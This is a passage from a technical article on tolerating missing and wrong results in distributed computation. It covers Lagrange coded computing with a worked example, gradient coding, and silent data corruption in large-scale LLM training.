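- If A of the points it receives are also wrong, the true polynomial still passes through at least N − S − A of them. A false polynomial that fits just as many must share at least N − S − 2A points with the true one. If that number is d + 1 or more, the two are identical. The server can therefore find the true polynomial if N is at least d + 1 + S + 2A.

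A missing result removes one point, so the server needs one extra result. A wrong result requires two extra results, one to replace the lost point and one to rule out the false curve. Thambidurai and Park's formula for flight computers likewise requires one extra component for a visible fault and two for a fault that sends the same wrong value to every recipient.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Lagrange Coded Computing*, apply this to calculations on large datasets. Suppose a server wants the squares of 3 and 5. It finds the line through 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2, which is 2z + 1, and gives six machines the line's values at positions 3 to 8. Each machine squares its number as though it were ordinary data. One machine is silent and another returns a wrong result:

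| Position z | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the machine holds | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Correct square | 49 | 81 | 121 | 169 | 225 | 289 |
| Result the server receives | 49 | 81 | 100 | 169 | 225 | None |

The correct results lie on a quadratic curve, (2z + 1)². It passes through four of the five points received, and no other quadratic can pass through more than three. The server can therefore identify the right curve and calculate its values at positions 1 and 2, which are 9 and 25. The point that is not on the curve came from the machine that returned a wrong result.

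The general condition is

(K + T − 1) × deg f + S + 2A + 1 ≤ N

where K is the number of blocks of data, f is the polynomial that the machines calculate, deg f is its degree, and T is the number of machines that may pool what they hold without learning anything about the data. In the example, K is 2, T is 0, deg f is 2, and S and A are both 1, so six machines are enough. Hiding the data from any single machine raises the number to eight.

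Coding saves more machines as the data grows. To tolerate one missing result and one wrong one with ten blocks of data, plain repetition needs four copies of each calculation, or 40 machines, whereas the code needs 22. Yu and colleagues ran linear regression on 40 machines and finished 6.8 to 13.4 times faster than without coding, but they tested only delays, not wrong results.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) confirmed, in a learning system, that a Byzantine device uses up twice as much of the system's fault tolerance as a missing one. In clusters of six devices, with e Byzantine devices and s missing ones, the server recovered the result in every round as long as 2e + s was at most 3. The design could tolerate three missing devices, or one missing device and one Byzantine one.

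Lagrange coding works only for polynomials, and most neural networks include steps that are not polynomials. For gradients of any kind, Yu and colleagues cite DRACO, a scheme that must repeat the computation 2A + 1 times to tolerate A wrong machines, so tolerating one triples the work. Codes that handle only missing gradients require less work, but *Probabilistic Gradient Coding via Structure-Preserving Sparsification* (2026) notes that their workload also rises with the number of missing gradients they must tolerate. Codes also don't check the training data, so they can't detect a phone that calculates a correct gradient from its own false examples.

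### Hardware that silently computes wrong results

Large training runs can suffer Byzantine faults without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a defective processor returns a wrong result without an error message, and a heartbeat monitor would not detect the fault. The cause is usually a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025).

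The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one bit of 0.5 can change it by about one part in eight million or turn it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The small error is negligible next to the ordinary noise of training, but the large one can ruin the shared model as soon as the server averages it in.

Errors between these extremes are harder to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that the training loss, the usual measure of progress, could stay much the same while the model's parameters drifted away from their correct values. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also observed short spikes in the loss and lasting changes in parameters. They built a detector that makes the system repeat the latest training step when an update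 looks suspicious, and it worked on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The retry can correct a wrong result because the detector triggers it. If the defect is permanent, the repeated step should run on a different machine.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the calculations that most need protection from errors. When a model processed text, errors in the part that decides which words to relate to one another had lasting effects. When it calculated gradients, the size of the numbers mattered more than where the error occurred. Xia and colleagues therefore repeat only the most sensitive calculations, and monitor or rescale others. On two models with about one billion parameters or fewer, training stayed close to normal under both rare and frequent faults, and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

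DRACO's threefold computation is a far larger overhead than that of selective protection, but it covers an attacker who chooses the error. Selective protection leaves some calculations unchecked and relies on hardware faults not being directed at them. Its overhead of 1.65% to 6.76% comes from tests with faults that the researchers injected, so it does not indicate how often real processors corrupt a training run. An operator needs that rate too, because even a small overhead may add more computation than occasionally returning to an earlier checkpoint, provided that someone notices the corruption in time.
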